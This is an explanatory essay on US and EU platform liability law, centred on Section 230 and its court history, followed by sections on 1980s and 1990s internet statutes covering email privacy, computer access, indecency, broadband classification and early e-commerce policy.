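Section 230 clearly overturned the Stratton Oakmont ruling, but it was less clear whether it also overturned the rule in Cubby, under which a distributor is liable once it knows that material it carries is defamatory. Zeran v. America Online settled that question in most American courts by holding that Section 230 protects internet companies from distributor liability too.

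In April 1995, six days after a bombing killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City, somebody posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the dead. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the post. Zeran ran his business from that number and could not easily change it. He told AOL, which removed the post, but similar ones soon appeared. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Nobody identified the author, so AOL was the only defendant he could hope to collect from.

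Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor and knew about the posts because he had told it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) a federal appeals court in Virginia ruled against him. It reasoned that in defamation law a distributor is a kind of publisher, so the ban on treating a service as a publisher protected distributors too. The judges also thought that making services liable once they received a complaint would defeat the purpose of the law. Every complaint would need a "careful yet rapid investigation", and a service that received thousands would find it safer to delete whatever people complained about.

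The second argument is stronger than the first. Congress wrote "publisher or speaker" and did not mention distributors, although the Cubby ruling had relied on the distinction between publishers and distributors five years earlier. In 2020, Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that another part of the same Act punished people who knowingly displayed obscene material to children, which he thought suggested that Congress did not mean to protect services that knew what they were hosting. Most courts have still followed Zeran, including the California Supreme Court in 2006.

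### One post under three laws

Congress and the EU later chose other liability rules. To compare them, suppose Anna writes on a forum that a builder called Bell took her deposit and disappeared. She illustrates the post with a photograph that Bell took for his own website. Bell tells the company hosting the forum that the story is false.

Under Section 230, the host can ignore his complaint about the accusation. He can sue Anna, but the post may stay up even if he wins. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that the review site Yelp did not have to obey an order to delete reviews that a lower court had found defamatory.

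The photograph falls under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 512 protects a host from copyright damages only if it registers an agent to receive complaints, has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers and removes material promptly after a valid notice. In his notice, Bell must identify the photograph, state that he believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, and declare under penalty of perjury that he acts for the copyright owner. The host then takes the photograph down and tells Anna. If she sends a counter-notice saying that this was a mistake, the host must restore the photograph after 10 to 14 business days unless Bell has sued her by then. A host that ignores Bell's notice loses the statutory protection, but Bell would still have to prove infringement to hold it liable.

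In the EU one rule covers both complaints. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host is not liable for illegal material as long as it doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept that rule and set out what a complaint must contain. A complaint counts as giving the host knowledge only if it would let a diligent company see that the material is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". Bell's proof that he took the photograph would probably be enough. His bare denial that he kept Anna's money probably would not, but bank records showing a refund might. A host that deletes the post must give Anna its reasons, and larger platforms must let her appeal.

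| | Section 230 | Section 512 | EU hosting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Most civil claims except intellectual property | Copyright | Illegal material of almost any kind |
| Effect of a valid complaint | Usually none | Host must remove the material to stay protected | Host must act if the complaint shows clear illegality |
| Poster's remedy for wrongful removal | None in the law | Counter-notice | Reasons from the host, and an appeal on larger platforms |
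| Deterrent to false complaints | Hardly needed | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | Platforms must suspend people who often send baseless notices |
| General duty to monitor posts | No | No | No |

The hosts' incentives differ more than the table suggests. Suppose Anna's post earns the host one cent in advertising, and that losing a lawsuit over it would cost $20,000. If *p* is the chance that leaving the post up leads to such a loss, deleting it is cheaper whenever

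*p* × $20,000 > $0.01

which means any chance above one in two million. A host that must act on complaints will therefore delete a great deal of lawful material unless its users or the law push back. Under Section 230 the left side is zero, so even a host that is certain the post is false has no legal reason to delete it. It may have commercial ones, because advertisers and users leave unpleasant sites.

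The EU's Court of Justice has since added a stricter rule for personal data. In December 2025 it ruled on a case in which an advertisement on a Romanian site falsely offered a woman's sexual services and gave her photographs and telephone number. The site removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator of an online marketplace has its own duties under data protection law, including checking advertisements with sensitive personal data before publishing them. It also held that the hosting rule does not excuse the operator from these duties, so Zeran would have had a much better case in the EU.

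### Liability rules and investment

Section 230 took effect across the United States at once, so researchers have no group of American companies without its protection to use as a comparison. They have studied its effects with less direct methods.

Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard, studied a different legal change in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011). A technology trade association funded the study. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the cable company Cablevision did not itself infringe copyright by storing television recordings for its customers on its own servers. Lerner compared venture capital for cloud computing with other technology investment, in the United States and in Europe, before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion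 in venture capital over two and a half years.

The comparison with Europe helps rule out a worldwide boom as the explanation, but cloud computing was growing fastest in the United States at that time for other reasons, such as Amazon's early lead. The study is good evidence that investors respond to a clearer legal position. But the ruling was about the companies' own copying, so the study provides little evidence of how much protection from liability for other people's posts is needed to attract investors.

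The Copia Institute, a think tank run by the technology writer Mike Masnick, reported in *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (2019) that American companies built on users' material were five times as likely as European ones to raise more than $10 million, and nearly ten times as likely to raise more than $100 million. Only part of this gap can come from the law, because the United States also has far more venture capital than Europe and a single large market. Social networks and review sites also operate in Europe under the knowledge rule, although most of the largest began in America.

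### Mistaken and abusive copyright notices

The evidence on section 512 is better, because some companies publish the notices they receive. In *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (2006), Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter read 876 notices from a public archive, most of them sent to Google. They found that about 31 per cent raised a serious legal question, such as a plausible claim of fair use, which allows some copying for purposes like criticism. Businesses complaining about apparent competitors sent 57 per cent of the notices that asked Google to remove links from its search results.

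Ten years later, most notices came from software. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of the more than 108 million removal requests that the archive had received in six months. About 4 per cent were fundamentally wrong because the material did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. That would be some 4.5 million requests in the full set. Another 28 per cent or so were of questionable validity, for example because the notice did not clearly identify the infringing file.

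These requests mostly concerned Google's web search, and a questionable notice can still identify a pirated film, so the figures don't mean that almost a third of the removals were wrong. But a 4 per cent error rate is high for an automated system that can delete people's writing and pictures without a judge. The penalty for false notices has done little to lower it. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube take down a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, got the video back after about six weeks and sued, in a case that lasted until 2018. The Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before complaining, but that an honest belief is enough, even an unreasonable one.

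European hosts have also removed lawful material too readily. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom put a text by the nineteenth-century author Multatuli, long out of copyright, on sites at ten Dutch internet providers. It then used a free email account to complain in the name of a made-up society. Seven of the ten providers deleted the text. The test was small, and it took place long before the Digital Services Act required notices to include evidence and hosts to give reasons for removals. Still, the result is consistent with the one-cent post calculation.

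### The sex-trafficking exception of 2018

Congress has made only one major direct cut to Section 230, because of the classified advertising site Backpage. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston dismissed a lawsuit by three women whom traffickers had advertised on the site when they were minors, some as young as fifteen. The judges said the remedy was new legislation. A Senate investigation found in January 2017 that Backpage had been deleting words such as "lolita" from advertisements and then publishing the rest, which hid the evidence that a child was for sale.

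The exception, known as FOSTA (the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act), became law on 11 April 2018. It let victims bring federal civil claims against websites for sex trafficking and let states prosecute. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. But federal agents had seized Backpage five days earlier, under laws that Section 230 had never blocked.

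The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law's results in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). By March 2021, almost three years after the law passed, prosecutors had brought the new charge in only one case. They told the GAO that they already had success with racketeering and money-laundering charges. One person had sought damages under the new section, and a court had dismissed the claim. Meanwhile the market for commercial sex had split among many sites, some of which had moved abroad, and investigators found it harder to gather evidence. According to the GAO, the FBI found it much harder to identify victims after Backpage closed.

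Much of that change resulted from the seizure and would have happened without the new law. The effect on other companies is easier to trace to the law. Two days after the Senate approved the bill, Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States, most of which had nothing to do with trafficking. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services.

In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers about the closures. About 72 per cent of the online respondents said their income had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The researchers recruited only 98 online respondents, through their own networks, so these figures describe a group that was probably hit hard.

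The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp studied the effect on violence from the opposite direction, comparing American cities before and after Craigslist opened an erotic services section there, mostly in the early 2000s. They estimated that the section cut the number of women murdered by 10 to 17 per cent, perhaps because sex workers could screen clients and work indoors. An effect that large is hard to believe, because an earlier study of police records had put sex workers at only 2.7 per cent of female murder victims. Unless the records missed most of these victims, preventing every one of their murders would not reduce the total by that much.

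Courts also read the exception narrowly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that victims must show that the website's own conduct broke the criminal law on trafficking, which usually means proving that it knowingly took part. Congress had wanted to make it easier to sue sites that ignored trafficking, but lawful services closed for fear of liability, and few victims won money under the law.

### Known harm without a remedy

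The failure of one badly designed exception does not justify protecting companies that know about a specific harm and do nothing. In 2016 a former boyfriend of Matthew Herrick, a New York actor, created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and used them to invite strangers to Herrick's home and workplace, saying that Herrick would resist as part of a fantasy. More than a thousand men turned up. Herrick and his friends reported the profiles about a hundred times without result, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of nearly all his claims in 2019. Grindr could have found the profiles and then blocked them at very little cost.

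In another case, someone tricked two boys into making sexual videos, which ended up on Twitter. According to their complaint, Twitter reviewed the material after one of them reported it, found no violation of its rules, and removed it only when a federal agent asked. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked most of their claims. The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, according to Mealey's *High Court Distributes Petition For Conference In CDA Violations Suit Against X* (2026).

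Defenders of Section 230 reply that nobody can write a rule for these cases that doesn't also cover the others. A host with millions of complaints cannot quickly tell one like Herrick's from one sent by a builder who wants a true review removed. *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, proposed a compromise in which a service would keep its protection if it took reasonable steps to prevent or deal with unlawful uses that it knew about. This would have helped Herrick. It would also make a company prove that its steps were reasonable, perhaps to a jury, whereas a judge can now often dismiss a case after reading only the plaintiff's complaint. A large company could afford this more easily than a small forum could.

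The compromise is close to what Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend in their theory of regulation, which is to protect companies from liability if they meet a standard. A published list of required steps would be more predictable than the word "reasonable", but someone would have to keep it up to date.

### Product design

Since about 2021, injured people have had more success suing over how a service works than over what its users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a car crash argued that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because the company could have removed the filter without looking at users' messages.

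Courts draw fine distinctions when they apply that test. On 3 November 2026, in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a trafficking victim from suing Instagram's owner, Meta, over its failure to ban traffickers or verify users' ages, because both concern who may publish. Section 230 also barred her claim that Instagram should have warned users. But the court let her proceed with a claim that the tools for reporting trafficking were inadequate, because Meta could improve them without monitoring what users post. The ruling is not binding precedent, and the judges did not decide whether the reporting-tools claim is otherwise valid.

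The surviving claim comes closest to Herrick's complaint. A company that makes reporting difficult could now have to explain why, though the claim does not require it to act on every report. Oddly, a company might have to build a good reporting tool and still be free to ignore the reports.

Other plaintiffs have sued over features they consider addictive. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta argued that Section 230 should defeat the verdict because she was addicted to other people's material, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused the companies a new trial in June, The News International reported in *Google, Meta appeal for youth social media addiction case denied* (2026). Meta's argument has some force, since endless scrolling would not hold anyone's attention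 on a site with no posts. But if courts accepted it in full, Section 230 would protect almost every feature of a social network, including many that work the same way regardless of what users post.

### Recommendations

In 1996 most online services listed messages by date or topic. Today's services choose which posts to show each user, and the families of people killed in terrorist attacks have argued that this choice is the company's own act. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the family in *Gonzalez v. Google* accepted that Google was not liable for hosting ISIS videos but argued that it was liable for recommending them. The Supreme Court disposed of the case in 2023 without ruling on that argument.

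Lower courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok recommended to her. A few weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as its own expression under the First Amendment. Relying on *Moody*, the judges reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's own speech, it is not information from "another" provider, and Section 230 does not apply.

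The weakness of this reasoning is that publishers also select what they publish. A newspaper's choice of readers' letters is its own expression too, and Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of what others wrote. The Ninth Circuit still takes that view. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook*, the court rejected the argument that *Moody* had changed the law and held that the plaintiff could not avoid Section 230 by blaming the algorithm that connected her with traffickers. Some judges on the court disagree, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, noted of a ruling in April 2026.

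In 2022 a racist gunman murdered ten Black people in a Buffalo supermarket. Victims' families sued social media companies, arguing that their sites had radicalised him. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an intermediate New York court threw out the claims, holding that Section 230 covers recommendations. The state's highest court also ruled for the companies on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026).

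But the court gave a different reason for most of them. Eric Goldman, a law professor who generally defends Section 230, explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026) that the claims against Meta, YouTube and Reddit failed because the murders were too extraordinary a result of the sites' design. Only the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan failed under Section 230, because the complaints had not said what was addictive about those services. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could link a platform's design to damage to young users' mental health. The ruling therefore helps companies sued over a stranger's crime much more than companies sued by their own users. It also suggests that ordinary law can dispose of some weak cases without Section 230, although the families and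 companies in this case waited years for the answer.

### The ruling of 10 August 2026

Thousands of lawsuits against social media companies over harm to young people are before one federal judge in California. She held that Section 230 blocked some of the claims by states, school districts and families, but she let others continue. Normally a defendant can appeal only when the whole case is over, but Meta appealed at once. It argued that Section 230 gave it immunity from suit, a right not to face a trial, and that it would lose that right if it had to wait until the case ended to appeal.

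In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms* the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument and dismissed the appeal. The judges held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, and a court can still enforce it after a trial by overturning the judgment. Immunity from suit is rare, and Congress must grant it clearly. The court contrasted Section 230 with a law on charities and antitrust claims that expressly includes "the right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial".

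Meta cited a provision in Section 230 that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law. The judges read it as a rule about which law prevails when state and federal law conflict. They noted that the original House version lacked the provision and that a committee had added it among what its report called "minor modifications". They thought it would be surprising if Congress had created a right to avoid trials that way. A federal appeals court in Denver had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

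The ruling does not narrow the claims that Section 230 blocks, a question the judges avoided, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. Judges can still dismiss a case at the start. If the trial judge refuses, the company must now usually go through discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents and answer questions, and then a trial before it can appeal. A trial judge can permit an earlier appeal, but the judge in this case had already refused Meta once.

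Critics think that this removes most of the law's value. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), published on Techdirt, the technology blog he runs, Masnick argues that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases thrown out as early as possible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accuses the judges of ignoring the 2008 Roommates.com decision, in which the full court wrote that websites need protection from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles", as well as from liability. The August opinion cites that decision on other points. The judges reasoned that no previous case in the circuit had decided whether a company could appeal immediately, so loose references to immunity in earlier opinions did not bind them.

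Cost is a fair worry for small companies, because a weak lawsuit that reaches discovery can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to defend. But early dismissal was never as quick or certain as its defenders imply. David Ardia's *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (2010) studied 184 court decisions on Section 230 and found that more than a third of the claims survived the defence. Companies that won under Section 230 took almost a year on average to do so. The ruling mostly affects cases where a trial judge has already found that at least part of the claim may be valid.

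Sixteen days after the ruling, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The trial was already under way, so the ruling was probably only one of the pressures on the company. That month Meta also asked the Supreme Court to decide, in a case from Nevada, what it means to treat a service as a publisher (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

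### Bills to repeal or narrow Section 230

In December 2025 ten senators, five from each party, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025). It would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law and put nothing in its place. Despite the bill's name, this is not a sunset clause, which would let lawmakers renew the protection when it runs out. Senator Dick Durbin's office said the bill would let people harmed online hold the companies accountable (*Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025). Opponents told The Washington Times (2026) that platforms would either censor too much or give up moderating, which is the choice Prodigy faced in 1995.

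After a repeal, courts might not return to the Stratton Oakmont ruling, since no higher court had endorsed it, and might well prefer the distributor rule from Cubby. The answer would be uncertain for several years and could differ from state to state. The two-year delay may be meant to force Congress to agree on a replacement before the repeal takes effect. The bill went to a committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

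A narrower change is more likely to pass. In *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026), Allison Mollenkamp reports that a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year, includes a measure to help victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms. Victims could sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Including recklessness makes the measure broader than the Ninth Circuit's reading of the 2018 exception, because a company could be liable for ignoring an obvious risk even if it didn't know of the particular crime. Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley have also introduced a separate bill to stop companies from sending such cases to private arbitration, as the gaming platform Roblox has tried to do.

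## Early internet laws written around the technology of the time

Whether Section 230 applies depends on who wrote the material, a question that makes sense for any technology. Congress tied several other laws to the way people used computers and telephones in the 1980s and 1990s, much as it had tied the 1912 radio law to telegraph messages. In the words of the Brookings essay *Governing the AI transition* (2026), "lawmakers tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". When people's habits changed, Congress rarely rewrote the definitions, so judges and regulators had to decide what the old words now meant.

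### Email older than 180 days

In 1986 email was a paid service with few users. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), a report on the bill, describes subscribers dialing in to an email company's computer by phone to collect their messages. If the recipient had no account, the company could print the message and mail it. Companies often kept copies for about three months as a precaution.

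The committee feared that the Constitution did not protect copies of email held by a company. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant to search a person's home or papers. But in 1976 the Supreme Court had held that bank customers could not object when the government obtained their records from the bank, and a court might treat email the same way. The 1986 Act therefore gave email protection it might not otherwise have had.

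Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a message's protection depends on its age. If the message has been in storage for 180 days or less, the government needs a warrant, so a judge must first find probable cause. For an older message, the government can use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance, or a court order with a lower standard of proof. If it does, it must notify the customer, but it can often delay the notice.

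The 180-day cutoff was a technical proxy, a measurable feature that a law uses in place of what lawmakers care about, as some AI laws use computing power. Here, lawmakers cared whether the owner still wanted the message. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act Amendments Act of 2013* (2013), Congress expected people to download their mail and companies then to delete it, within six months at most, so older mail looked abandoned. Storage later became so cheap that people deliberately kept years of mail on their providers' computers, and the law gave that mail the weakest protection.

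The main challenge came from Steven Warshak, whose company sold herbal supplements and who was under investigation for fraud. His email account worked as Congress had imagined, because his provider, NuVox, deleted messages once he had downloaded them. In October 2004 the government told NuVox to keep copies without telling him. It then used a subpoena and a court order to obtain about 27,000 emails. Warshak did not learn of either until May 2006.

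The Sixth Circuit, in *USA v. Harriet Warshak* (2010), held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. The judges compared an email provider to a post office, which handles letters without giving the police a right to read them. They distinguished the 1976 ruling because a bank uses its customers' records in its own business, while NuVox only carried Warshak's messages to him. They held the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government read such mail without a warrant. The court still refused to overturn Warshak's conviction over the emails, because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith.

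The ruling binds federal courts in only four states (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee), although the large email companies have since insisted on a warrant everywhere. The judges also left open whether the protection covers customers whose contracts say the provider will audit and monitor their messages.

Few people defend the 180-day rule. The Department of Justice (2015) agreed in a statement to Congress that there was "no principled basis" for it. In April 2016, the House voted 419 to 0 to remove it (EPIC, *House Passes Narrow ECPA Update*, 2016). The bill then stalled in the Senate over amendments its supporters would not accept, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2017).

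The main disagreement was about agencies that enforce civil law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, relied on subpoenas and could not seek warrants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*. The Justice Department gave the example of a bankrupt polluter whose cloud provider holds the only copies of the company's email. The Senate Judiciary Committee had dismissed similar worries in 2013, arguing that civil agencies had coped for decades with the warrant requirement for newer mail. That is only a partial answer, because before Warshak an agency could often wait for a message to turn 181 days old.

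Members of both parties tried again in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Email Privacy Act* (2026) would remove the 180-day language and require a warrant for the contents of stored messages of any age. It went to the House Judiciary Committee in May and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, complained that only an appeals court ruling now protects old email, according to the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson's *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (2026).

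That protection has since grown somewhat stronger. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain phone users' location data from a company, and generally need a warrant (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). The case did not concern the contents of email, but it weakens the 1976 bank ruling as an argument for reading them. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), Congress expected the 1986 Act to last a decade or perhaps two before it needed updating.

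### Access "without authorization"

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the same month as the email law. The Act made it a crime to obtain certain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The meaning was fairly clear in 1986 because the Act mainly protected government and bank computers, which had known users with accounts, and anyone else was an intruder. Congress never defined "without authorization", and in 1996 it extended the law to almost any computer used in interstate commerce, which now means almost any device on the internet.

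Most people who use these computers have permission, but with conditions. An employer may forbid personal use of its laptops, and a website's terms may require users to give their real names. For years, whether breaking such a condition was a federal crime depended on where it happened. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that an employee who had decided to compete with his employer lost his authorisation to use the company's laptop when he became disloyal. In 2010 the appeals court in Atlanta upheld the conviction of a government employee who had used a Social Security database to look up women he knew.

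The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in 2012. A former recruiter, David Nosal, had persuaded colleagues to download names from their firm's database so that he could start a rival business. The court held that they had not exceeded their authorised access, because the firm let them use the database. Otherwise, it warned, people could commit a federal crime by exaggerating their looks on a dating site in breach of its terms. In 2008 a Los Angeles jury had already convicted a Missouri woman, Lori Drew, for breaking MySpace's terms with a fake profile used to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. The judge later threw out the verdict.

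The Supreme Court settled much of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. The Court held, six to three, that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or folders, whatever his reasons for looking.

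Suppose two employees sell their company's salary list. One works in payroll and could open the file at any time. The other had no access to the payroll folder and found a way in. Only the second has violated this part of the Act, although the first may have broken other laws. The dissenters thought this conflicted with the ordinary meaning of permission, since a valet who is allowed to park a car is not allowed to take it for a joyride. The majority answered that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who read the news or send private email on a work computer.

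The email law of 1986 uses a similar phrase about exceeding authorisation, and the Senate report on it gives the example of a subscriber who opens other subscribers' mailboxes. The Court read the computer crime law in much the same way 35 years later, which suggests that the narrow meaning was also the natural one in 1986.

The Court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to make access unauthorized or whether it takes a technical barrier such as a password. The question matters most for public websites, which have terms of use but no such barrier. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, had probably not accessed the site "without authorization". LinkedIn still won on its contract claim, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. Contract law could therefore deal with the dispute without criminal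 liability.

### Indecency and age checks

The Communications Decency Act of 1996, which also contains Section 230, made it a crime to send "indecent" material over the internet to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. Congress borrowed these terms from broadcasting, where the Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that officials could penalise indecent programmes.

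In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down both provisions as applied to indecent material, with two justices willing to save a small part. It relied on facts that a lower court had gathered about the internet of 1996, when about 40 million people used it:

- **Scarcity:** Broadcasters had to share a limited number of frequencies, but almost anyone could publish online.
- **Accident:** A listener could stumble on an indecent programme by turning a dial. Internet users seldom came across sexual material by chance, because reaching it took several deliberate steps.
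- **Age checks:** A commercial pornography site could ask for a credit card, but many non-commercial sites could not afford to, and nobody had an effective way to check ages in email, newsgroups or chat rooms.

The Court ruled against the law because speakers could not tell children from adults online, so the only safe way to obey it was to stop publishing material that adults had a right to see. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with most of the result, compared the law to zoning that keeps children out of certain shops but lets adults in. She thought such zones might become possible online once screening technology was widely available, which it was not in 1997.

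A 2023 Texas law required commercial websites to check visitors' ages, for example with government identification, if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that only two in five American households had internet access at home in 1999, while about 95 per cent of teenagers had access to a smartphone in 2024. The majority did not overrule *Reno*, reasoning that the 1996 ban had kept material from adults altogether, while the Texas law only made them prove their age.

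Justice Elena Kagan and the other dissenters objected that the Court had applied a more lenient test than in *Reno* and later cases, though Kagan thought the Texas law might have passed the stricter one. The choice of test will matter for future laws, because adults who must show identification to read something legal may decide not to read it. New facts about technology can justify a different result under the same test, but they are a weaker reason to change the test.

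Only the first of the three facts is still clearly true. Age checks now exist, and services that choose what to show people have made accidental exposure much more common. But courts would probably still strike down the 1996 ban, because it applied to private individuals as well as businesses and covered far more than pornography.

### Telecommunications or information service

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which included the indecency ban, also divided communications services into two classes. A telecommunications service, sold to the public, carries information unchanged between points the user chooses. An information service lets users store, process or retrieve information by means of telecommunications. Telephone companies fell into the first class, so an older law required them to serve everyone on reasonable terms without unfair discrimination, a duty that information services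 did not have.

The distinction suited 1996, when someone who wanted to go online made an ordinary telephone call to a company such as America Online. The telephone company carried the call and America Online supplied information such as email and news, usually on separate bills. Then telephone and cable companies began to sell fast connections and internet access as a single product, which matched both definitions. The FCC, which regulates telephone companies as well as broadcasters, had to choose one definition, and it reversed its decision repeatedly.

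| Year | Decision | Class of home internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FCC classifies telephone companies' high-speed lines | Telecommunications |
| 2002 | FCC classifies internet access over cable | Information |
| 2005 | Supreme Court upholds the 2002 decision, and the FCC extends it to telephone companies | Information |
| 2015 | FCC reverses itself | Telecommunications |
| 2017 | FCC reverses itself again | Information |
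| 2024 | FCC restores its 2015 position | Telecommunications |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit sets aside the 2024 decision | Information |

The FCC's classification of broadband decided whether it could enforce net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic or charge websites for priority. In 2008 the FCC ordered the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing, but a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2010 that the FCC had no authority to do so. The FCC then wrote formal rules, and in 2014 the same court threw out most of them because they imposed a telephone company's duties on what the FCC had classified as an information service. That ruling led the FCC to reverse its classification in 2015.

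Much of the argument was about small technical features. When a customer types a website's name, the provider usually looks up its numerical address. One side called this information processing, and the other called it a routine part of running a network, like finding a telephone number. The underlying disagreement was over whether a cable company should be free to slow down a competitor's videos, and neither view of the lookup had much bearing on that.

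Courts let the FCC switch because a 1984 doctrine required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In 2016 they upheld the 2015 decision, and in 2019 they upheld most of the opposite decision. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the 1996 definitions for itself and held that internet providers offer an information service because they give customers the ability to retrieve information stored elsewhere.

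This reading is awkward because a telephone line also lets a caller retrieve stored information, such as a recorded weather forecast, yet nobody doubts that telephone service is telecommunications. But the ruling did stop the policy from changing after each election. Supporters of net neutrality decided in August 2025 not to ask the Supreme Court to review it, so a national rule would now probably need an Act of Congress. California and a few other states have their own rules, which is one reason it is hard to tell how much difference the federal rules made.

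### The 1997 framework for electronic commerce

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy statement written by a group under presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead". It called on governments to avoid undue restrictions on online trade and to keep any necessary rules simple and predictable. It also opposed new taxes and customs duties on internet commerce and called for industry to regulate itself wherever it could.

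Several of these promises worked out. Congress barred new taxes on internet access in 1998 and gave electronic signatures legal force in 2000. ICANN, a private non-profit, took over managing domain names. But the private sector built on earlier public decisions, as Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) points out. The government had paid for much of the early network, and the first internet companies reached customers over lines that telephone companies had to open to everyone on equal terms.

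The framework worked less well for privacy. It said that websites should tell people what information they collected and give them a choice about its use, and that industry codes, with ways to settle complaints, should ensure this. It warned that the government would come under pressure to step in if self-regulation failed. A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, surveyed about 1,400 websites. More than 85 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent of the commercial sites in its random sample told visitors anything about what they did with it.

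Congress acted quickly to protect children's privacy online but waited to legislate for adults. Starting in 2000, websites had to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. By 2000, 88 per cent of the sites in the FTC's new sample said something about privacy, a large improvement. But only a fifth of those collecting personal information at least partly met all four of the agency's standards: notice, choice, access to one's own data and security. The FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. In 2001 a new chairman dropped the request and promised to enforce existing law instead.

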